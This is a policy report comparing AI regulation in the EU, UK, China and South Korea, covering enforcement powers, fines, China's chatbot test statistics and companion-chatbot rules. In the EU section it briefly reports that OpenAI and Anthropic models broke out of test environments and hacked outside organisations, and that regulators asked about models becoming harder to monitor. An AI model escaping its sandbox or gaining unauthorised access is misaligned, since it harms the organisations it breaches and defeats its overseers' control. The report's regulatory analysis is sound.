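Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, while other developers must show compliance some other way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

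Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code of practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025. Article 55 still binds these companies if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU, but the AI Office has to judge their compliance without an agreed set of measures. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, whether or not their developers signed.

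### Powers and fines

The duties on model providers took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them and relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled.

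*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation is itself punishable.

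The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over the AI systems in its remit. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them. They can also order a company to preserve data and can make its commitments legally binding. A company that doesn't comply risks a penalty for each day of delay, of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These daily penalties apply to systems but not to models, so a developer faces more pressure to cooperate over its chatbot than over the underlying model.

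Whether the AI Office or a national authority is in charge, the maximum fine for AI systems is €35 million or 7% of turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to mid-sized companies, except for prohibited practices. For a hiring-software company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, this reduced the maximum fine for breaking its monitoring duties from €15 million to €3 million.

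The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to use its powers over a system. Under draft rules, any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### What the Commission has done since August

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had sent out questions but had not announced any formal investigation or fine under its new powers over models.

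The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each letter was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received a letter. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies. Its spokesman said that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that some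 developers received no letter because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

A company that ignores a "simple" request may risk a fine. Under the Omnibus's rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer such a request but may not give a false answer. The Act's article on fines for model providers does not distinguish simple requests from others and penalises any failure to comply.

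In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. On 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies.

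On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declared the AI Act "fully enforced" and raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). However, the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect.

In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. It did so because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that summarises a Euronews report. By late November, Uuk writes, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

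Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

A formal investigation would face a legal problem because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt the Act covers the summer's incidents, since both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

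The Commission has some grounds to argue that providers' duties begin before a model is released. According to a recital, providers of models with systemic risk should take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a Code under which risk assessments begin before release. But a recital cannot override an article, and breaking a promise in a voluntary code is not in itself an offence. The Commission would have a much stronger case if the models involved were already on sale at the time, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on sale.

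If the exemption applies, the AI Office could fine a developer under the AI Act for inadequate paperwork on a model that had harmed nobody, but not for letting an unreleased model hack another company.

### Staff and money

The AI Office is small for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That is little more than one for each company that received a letter in August, and some of those companies release several major models a year. The Commission planned 40 new positions as enforcement began, according to Politis (*EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*), and a panel of 60 independent experts advises both the AI Office and the national authorities.

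The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no budget or headcount. It lets the AI Office recover the cost of an investigation from a company that has broken the rules on AI systems, but the office must first find the staff to investigate. Member states must report their authorities' staff and funding to the Commission every two years, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish the figures.

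## How does the United Kingdom hold deployers to account without an AI statute?

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Instead, at least 13 regulators, by Computer Weekly's count, apply existing laws, such as those on data protection, discrimination and product safety, to AI as they would to any other technology. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February that an organisation has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or a simpler statistical method (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

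Most of these laws take effect when somebody uses a system, so they fall mainly on deployers. A UK employer with a hiring tool doesn't have to work out whether the tool is high-risk, and its duties apply now rather than from December 2027. The UK is not stricter than the EU, though, because EU employers are subject to similar data protection and equality laws, and the UK has not added separate rules for AI.

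### Data protection and automated decisions

The Information Commissioner's Office regulates anyone who processes personal data, which includes almost every organisation that uses AI to make decisions about people. The rules on such decisions changed in February 2026, when the main data protection parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Until then, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone by fully automated means only if the person consented, a contract made it necessary or another law allowed it. It can now do so on most of the usual legal grounds for processing personal data, if it tells the person, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and offers a human review. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

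A decision is fully automated in law if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Recruiters who approve a tool's shortlist without reading the CVs would probably not count as meaningfully involved, and the ICO's research in March 2026 suggested that many employers who automate recruitment work in roughly this way. Applicants they reject have a right to a human review, but can use it only if they know the decision was automated.

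Reviews correct individual decisions but reveal little about patterns across them. Suppose that 5% of the applicants whom the hiring tool rejected asked for a review. The employer would receive 43 requests from women and 40 from men, and could not tell from those numbers that women were only 70% as likely as men to reach the shortlist.

When it investigates, the ICO can demand documents, inspect an organisation's systems and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. William Malcolm, an ICO director, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026) that the 2025 Act would also let his office require technical reports and compel witnesses for the first time. A technical report could include the selection ratio, even if the employer had never calculated it.

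Organisations must assess the risks before beginning high-risk processing and consult the ICO if they cannot reduce those risks enough. But Malcolm said the ICO has "no veto as such" over what they do next.

### Equality law

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits employers and service providers from discriminating, whether or not they use AI, but it does not require private employers to look for discrimination. Large employers must publish the gap between men's and women's pay, but no employer has to publish how many men and women it shortlists.

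Public bodies must also meet the public sector equality duty, which requires them to consider how their policies affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in a case that the campaigner Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police. It held that the force had breached the duty because it never checked whether its facial recognition system was biased by race or sex. The judges did not accept the manufacturer's refusal to disclose its training data as an excuse. A council that bought the CV tool would therefore be unwise to rely on the provider's test score of 94%.

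The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Act in Great Britain. It can investigate an organisation it suspects of discrimination and demand the organisation's records. Like the market surveillance authorities in the EU, the EHRC has difficulty finding grounds for suspicion, because no employer routinely sends it figures on who gets an interview.

### Financial services

Among UK rules, financial regulation comes closest to a duty to measure the outcomes of AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how banks, insurers and other financial firms treat their customers. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must regularly monitor their customers' outcomes, including whether some groups do worse than others, and their boards must review the results at least once a year. These requirements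 apply whether or not a firm uses AI to make its decisions.

If the bank with the faulty mortgage chatbot were British, the FCA would expect it to find out which customers were getting wrong answers and fix the problem. The FCA could ask for the bank's monitoring data or make the bank pay for an independent expert's report. It could also hold a senior manager personally responsible, because the bank must record who is in charge of each important part of its business.

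A bank still chooses what to measure. If it tracks complaints and waiting times but never checks a sample of its chatbot's answers, its annual report could look reassuring while customers keep missing payments they could have paused. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has so far preferred to apply its existing rules rather than write new ones for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach that could expose consumers to serious harm.

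### Medical devices

Medical devices are the main exception to Britain's usual practice of checking AI after release. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, so a general-purpose chatbot does not become one merely because a doctor asks it about a symptom. An independent body must certify medical device software before sale unless it is in the lowest risk class, which manufacturers certify themselves.

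The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supervises the medical device market. Manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents to the agency. Hospitals also have safety duties under National Health Service (NHS) standards, and their staff can report faults directly to the MHRA. But device law is aimed chiefly at manufacturers, while hospitals hold the patients' records. If software misses a tumour, the hospital may not find out until the patient returns months later. Someone there must then connect the late diagnosis with the software.

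In 2024 the MHRA set up the AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators, manufacturers and the NHS test ways to produce safety evidence for AI devices that don't fit easily into the existing rules. In the first round, the company Newton's Tree studied how hospitals could detect a fall in an AI tool's performance after installing it. The Airlock takes only a few products at a time, and taking part does not mean a product has been approved.

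### The transparency standard for public bodies

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use. Central government departments and many of the agencies that deliver public services must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Each record explains the tool's purpose, the data it uses, its risks and the part staff play in decisions. The requirement is government policy rather than statute, and councils and police forces can choose whether to take part.

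Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that they had published only 33 records by January. They have added more since, but when a tool has no record, readers still can't tell whether the department doesn't use it, considers it exempt or hasn't published the record yet.

A department can also complete a transparency record without publishing how many people the tool wrongly flagged, or whether it flagged some groups more often than others. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people who kept claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, they had not permanently left. Travel data could mislead if, for example, a family flew out and came home across the Irish land border, or never took their flight.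 A transparency record might have listed travel data as a source, but the 63% figure is known only because somebody checked what had happened to the families.

### The argument for sector regulators

Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to the internet than to a medicine, and that governments regulate better when they discuss particular harms. This is a good argument because software that sets loan prices has little in common with software that reads hospital scans. The FCA and MHRA already understand lending and medicine respectively, while a single AI regulator would have to learn both.

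The government also argues that it can close gaps as they appear. Narayan gave the example of chatbots that neither search the web nor connect users with one another, some of which could fall outside the Online Safety Act. Ministers sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring such chatbots under the Act. He also pointed to the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models before release with their developers' cooperation.

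Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks. Narayan cited the conditions on automated decisions in the 2025 Act, and said that regulators in most other areas check compliance after release. This barely answers her question, because an employer decides for itself whether it meets those conditions, and no official checks a hiring tool before the employer uses it on applicants.

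Checking afterwards can work well enough when people notice that something has gone wrong. For example, a customer who misses a mortgage payment because of a chatbot will probably complain. But a woman rejected by a hiring tool has no particular reason to complain, and the sector regulators have no routine way of learning about her case.

### What the regulators say they lack

The regulators complained more about resources than about their legal powers. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO has the powers it needs to intervene, though it "can always use more to do more". Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said it employs around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. He considered this enough to meet the challenge and named the speed of change as the biggest difficulty.

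The EHRC is much worse off. In 2012 the government set its budget at £17.1 million, the minimum the EHRC then needed to carry out its legal functions, and the budget had not changed when Stephenson gave evidence in February 2026. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years and expected only a small increase for the cost of living. Over that period the EHRC also took on more work, including enforcing the rules on pay gaps. She pointed out that live facial recognition was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now considering how to regulate it.

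In October 2025 another witness had gone further, telling a committee of the UK Parliament that regulators are "not well resourced or empowered to address AI". A frozen budget is easy to verify, even though regulators have an obvious interest in asking for money and perhaps in not losing work to a new body. The regulator with the frozen budget enforces the law against discriminatory hiring tools.

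### The Joint Committee's case for an AI Bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026, after more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, that existing laws are patchy and confused. It had heard of AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and of prisoner-profiling systems that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Even people who know AI was involved may struggle to find the right regulator.

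The report contains 20 formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' own summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also includes the main ones.

| | Position now | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Existing laws, mostly applied when someone uses a system | An AI Bill covering the whole supply chain, with heavier duties for riskier systems |
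| Approval before use | The ICO, EHRC and Ofcom cannot block a product | Prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights |
| Prohibited uses | No general list | Bans on uses such as subliminal techniques and guessing people's emotions, after a public consultation |
| Disclosure | Depends on the sector and on data protection law | A duty to state when and how organisations use AI that significantly affects people |
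| Automated decisions | Safeguards apply if no person was meaningfully involved | Stronger safeguards, and clarity that a person's mere presence is not enough |
| Oversight | At least 13 regulators | One independent body to take complaints, monitor harms and punish wrongdoing |

Rijo reports that the bans would also cover developing very powerful AI that could cause widespread harm and escape human control. The committee wants lighter rules for lower-risk uses, such as shopping and planning social events. It also prefers to put broad principles in the Bill and leave the details to codes of practice, which regulators can update faster.

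If the tool in the hiring example had needed prior approval, an official might well have approved it, because they would have seen much the same evidence as the provider, including the 94% score on test CVs. A single body that took complaints and monitored harms could be more useful than prior approval. If applicants to 40 employers complained about the same tool, the body could connect the complaints and ask all 40 for their shortlists. At present, some of those applicants might complain to the ICO and some to the EHRC, while most might not complain to anyone.

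Two of the regulators had reservations about a new body. Stephenson wanted the government first to fund the existing regulators properly and help them work together. Breeze said that a coordinating body should leave matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. These positions are compatible with a modest version of the committee's idea, in which the new body would receive complaints and collect data while the FCA, MHRA and others remain responsible for their own sectors. It would need the power to see deployers' records to do much more than forward complaints.

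The committee also wants the new law to implement in full the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights that Britain has signed but not ratified. Implementing the treaty might change less than its supporters hope. Malcolm said it would not materially change the ICO's powers, and Stephenson understood the treaty as bringing together existing human rights standards. Narayan saw no significant obstacle to implementing it, but said whether doing so would extend the rules for private companies was still an open question.

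The government had two months to respond to the report. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry.

### The law that ministers promised

The government had already promised a narrower AI law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, it said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers had described the bill's subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's", so even if it had passed, it would probably have changed nothing for an employer using an ordinary hiring tool. The witness who criticised regulators' resources in October 2025 told the UK Parliament that the consultation on the bill had reportedly been delayed until the following year.

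No AI bill had appeared when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. His government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy, and gave science to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that Narayan kept the AI portfolio and was promoted. He now works jointly for the new department and the Cabinet Office, and attends Cabinet.

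The change brought AI closer to the prime minister but did not settle what the law should cover. On 8 October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed further gaps in the law on the most capable models, including the lack of a statutory power to examine them.

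The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament, would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. He mentioned the reporting of near misses, and said officials were also planning how the government would respond when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, cause serious harm.

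A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government is to set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry. If ministers use these powers well, a hospital or water company could become one of the first British deployers with a legal duty that refers specifically to AI. But the duty would concern security, so a hospital might have to report an agent that disabled its computers but not a triage tool that consistently put older women at the back of the queue.

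On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
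- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He hopes to turn these guardrails into an international "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. International rules make sense for models that a few companies sell worldwide, but Britain doesn't need the G20's agreement to make British employers keep count of whom they reject. The guardrails on disclosure and independent checks are also addressed to developers rather than deployers.

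The government's new funding also goes mainly to security. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing the most capable AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is about 29 times the frozen annual budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC).

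## How does China test AI services before release and supervise them afterwards?

Companies must test a chatbot and file it with the government before offering it to the Chinese public. Britain requires nothing similar outside medical devices, and the EU's requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. China's requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content.

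### From test to filing number

The duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", as Digital Policy Alert translates the terms. Chinese regulators used the same phrase in 2018 for forums, blogs and chat rooms, and it covers almost any chatbot that is open to everyone. A company with such a service takes these steps:

1. It assesses the safety of its training data, its model's answers and its arrangements for users, either alone or with an outside testing body.
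2. It applies through the CAC's local office. The national CAC completes the filing, and the service receives a filing number.
3. Once the service is live, the company displays the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page, and labels the content that the service generates.

A company registers with the local office instead if it only uses someone else's filed model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which connects one program to another.

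By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications, according to a CAC notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Registrations more than doubled in those ten months, which suggests that much of the growth comes from companies building on other companies' models. The notice covers only successful applications and includes no test scores or count of rejections, so nobody outside the CAC can calculate how often the process stops a service.

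The algorithm registry is separate and older. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, traces it to 2022 rules on algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or schedule. Companies must file such an algorithm if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Rules from 2023 extended this duty to "deep synthesis", which includes generated text, voices and images. The developer of a public chatbot therefore often has to file both the algorithm and the service.

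The 2022 rules also prohibit companies from using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their preferences or buying habits. To check this, a regulator would need records of what different customers paid, which is much closer to measuring outcomes than anything in the chatbot test.

### The test in numbers

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the test and took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a full translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical information.

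The company builds a bank of questions covering all 31 risks, tests its model on a random sample and counts how many answers contain none of those risks. It also checks whether the model refuses the questions it should and answers the rest.

| | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers clean in each check |
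| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every question about politics, because the model has to answer most of them and give acceptable answers.

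A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that sample must be clean.

In March 2024, the standards committee TC260 published a technical document, TC260-003, that set the same minimum of 2,000 questions, samples of 1,000 with a 90% pass mark, and limits of 95% and 5% for refusals. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as setting a clear standard for the assessment in the Interim Measures. The document became a national standard in 2025, with detailed instructions for assessors on which records to inspect and which staff to interview.

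The standard's GB/T prefix marks it as recommended, and a vendor's catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classes it the same way. But filing is compulsory, and the standard's introduction lists supporting filing and registration among its purposes. Few companies are likely to ignore the standard, because they would then have to persuade officials by some other means.

### How much a pass proves

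Suppose that a chatbot gives clean answers to 89% of the questions its developer could have asked, which is just below the pass mark. In a random sample of 1,000, the expected number of clean answers is 890, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. The chatbot needs ten more than expected, which is roughly one standard deviation of luck. The exact probability comes from the binomial distribution:

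P(X ≥ 900) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.89^k × 0.11^(1000 − k), for k from 900 to 1,000, ≈ 0.17

So the chatbot would pass a single check about one time in six. The same calculation for other true rates gives:

| True rate of clean answers | Chance of passing one check |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The sampling test reliably distinguishes a system at 88% from one at 92%, and the second check makes it stricter. If both checks used independent samples and graded every answer correctly, the chatbot at 89% would pass both only about 3% of the time. In practice, the software check might be more lenient, because a keyword filter can miss a harmful answer that uses innocent words.

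Retakes weaken the test more than luck does. The standard doesn't limit attempts, and a company whose model gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would have about a 60% chance of passing the human check at least once if it drew five fresh samples. The company also writes its own questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model but doesn't require the company to keep them out of the final test. Companies must update the test bank every month, which helps, but they still choose how hard the new questions are.

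A single average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The bank must have at least 50 questions on gender discrimination. If a chatbot failed all 50 and passed the other 1,950, it would still score 97.5%. For services such as medical information, the bank must have at least 20 questions on whether answers are grossly inaccurate and 20 on whether they are useless. A medical chatbot could fail all 40 and still score 98%.

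The standard sets no separate pass mark for accuracy. It requires companies to take technical measures to reduce errors, but assessors only check that such measures exist. The test also does not measure what happens to users. It could show that a chatbot rarely insults women, but the score would not change if a student learned incorrect chemistry from the chatbot or a patient postponed seeing a doctor because of it.

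### When one company builds on another's model

The standard defines a service provider as anyone who provides generative AI services, whether through a page where users type questions or through an API. If a tutoring company builds a homework chatbot on a large developer's model, both companies are providers. The developer files its model, while the tutoring company registers its chatbot locally and names the model it uses.

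Under the Interim Measures, a provider also has the responsibility of a producer of online content. If the chatbot told children something unlawful, the tutoring company would struggle to defend itself by saying that someone else's model wrote it. Xie and colleagues note that the rules on deep synthesis similarly require both the service provider and the technology supplier to file their algorithms.

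China therefore puts provider duties on some organisations that would be deployers in the EU. A bank that bought a chatbot and offered it to its customers would probably be a provider in China, although officials would still have to decide whether the chatbot could influence public opinion. But an employer that used a model internally to rank CVs would normally fall outside these rules because it would offer nothing to the public. China's Personal Information Protection Law still requires automated decisions about people to be fair and transparent, and employers must assess the impact beforehand.

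### Supervision after release

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content in two ways. They must add a label that users can see or hear if people could mistake the content for real. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, which platforms check at upload. Labels reduce deception if they survive copying and editing, but they don't show whether the content is true.

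The standard requires providers to offer a way to complain, set deadlines for handling complaints and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Assessors check whether the provider met its own deadlines. They don't have to check whether complaints are rising, or whether one group of users complains more than others. Providers must also repeat the safety assessment in-house after important updates to a model.

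Providers must also screen what users type and publish rules for suspending service to anyone who repeatedly enters "illegal or unhealthy" information. They could use the same logs to count how often a chatbot gave bad advice, but the standard doesn't require this.

The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In April 2026 it began one against "AI application chaos" and opened a special channel for public complaints. Xinhua published the results of the first phase in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and those of the second in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

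| | First phase, reported on 6 July | Second phase, reported on 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.6 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Products penalised | Over 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products | Over 2,400 websites, apps and other products |

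Examples from the second phase include invented disaster scenes, face-swapped celebrities and videos that rewrote characters from the classic novel *Journey to the West*. Regulators also found sexual material in the profiles and conversations of several AI agents. If operators refuse to correct such problems, regulators can warn or fine them, or remove or close their products.

App stores do part of the enforcement. During the first phase, Huawei added a check for filing numbers and labels to its app store's review. This is an efficient way to catch unfiled apps, since a company kept out of the main app stores loses most of its potential customers.

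The campaign figures count what officials and platforms did. Without an estimate of how much unlawful content there was beforehand, they can't show whether people saw less of it afterwards. The total of 5.6 million items could mean that the filters were working well or that they had failed to stop that many items.

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, describes it as a foundation for governing AI. The law's article on AI states a policy of supporting AI research while strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives companies no new test to pass. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches by network operators to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million). China may later pass a broader AI law. The digest's July issue reports that the country's main planning agency has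 promised to speed up work on one.

### Companion chatbots

Of China's AI rules, those on companion chatbots come closest to regulating effects on users. These measures have applied since 15 July 2026 to services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, office assistants and study tools that don't involve such interaction.

Guo (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that providers may not flatter users excessively or encourage emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. They also may not manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions. Zhang and Cai (2026) add in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* that providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. A service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send a safety assessment to the provincial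 CAC.

The harms these bans cover are real but hard to test for. A question bank can catch a chatbot that praises self-harm in a single answer, but dependence develops over weeks, and every message could pass the test while the user gradually stopped seeing friends. To detect that, a provider would have to track how long people use the service and how they are doing, and compare them with similar people who don't use it. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the institute listed first among the drafters of the chatbot standard, told Guo that regulators still needed more detailed supervision and supporting standards.

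The lawyer Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, considers the measures among the most advanced in the world, but doubts that regulators can easily apply the central bans. She also points out that people can become dependent on a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Rules that separate companions from assistants will miss those users unless regulators look at how people use a product as well as how its maker describes it.

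The measures also don't clearly define who must comply, as Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, which proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. For example, if a small company built a virtual girlfriend on a large developer's model, the small company would choose the character and see the conversations, while the developer could change how readily the model flatters people.

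### Safety testing or control of speech?

There is a strong case that China has the most developed compulsory testing regime for AI services. More than a thousand services have gone through it, the pass marks are public, and companies must retest after important updates. The standard also covers widely recognised safety concerns such as privacy, discrimination and child protection. British and EU regulators have no comparable numerical test for an ordinary chatbot.

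CSET finds it unclear how far officials can enforce the standard's more demanding parts, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard. Their involvement probably made it more practical, but companies have an incentive to leave out tests they expect to fail.

The opposing view is that the regime mainly serves to control speech. The first risk on the standard's list is incitement to subvert state power, and the second includes harming the "national image". Companies need at least 50 test questions for each of the eight political risks, compared with 20 for each kind of privacy violation. They must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

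The filing rules support this view more strongly than the list of risks does. They start with services that can influence public opinion, whereas a regime designed mainly to prevent harm would start with the systems that can do the most damage to people's lives. A public chatbot that writes poems must pass the 2,000-question test, but an internal tool that an employer uses to reject thousands of applicants doesn't have to take it.

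## What do South Korea and Japan require of companies that deploy AI?

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers decisions that China's chatbot test leaves out, such as who gets a job or a loan. It took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules will start. Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, has no penalties. Both governments want to promote AI at least as much as to regulate it. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that Korean lawmakers boast that 80% to 90% of their Act is about promoting AI.

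### Three sets of duties

The Korean Act applies to AI business operators. These include developers, which make and supply AI, and AI-using business operators, which offer products or services that run on a developer's AI, such as an online shop's chatbot built on another company's language model. An operator's duties depend on the kind of AI it offers.

| Track | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
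| Transparency | Generative AI and high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the service uses AI, and label generated content |
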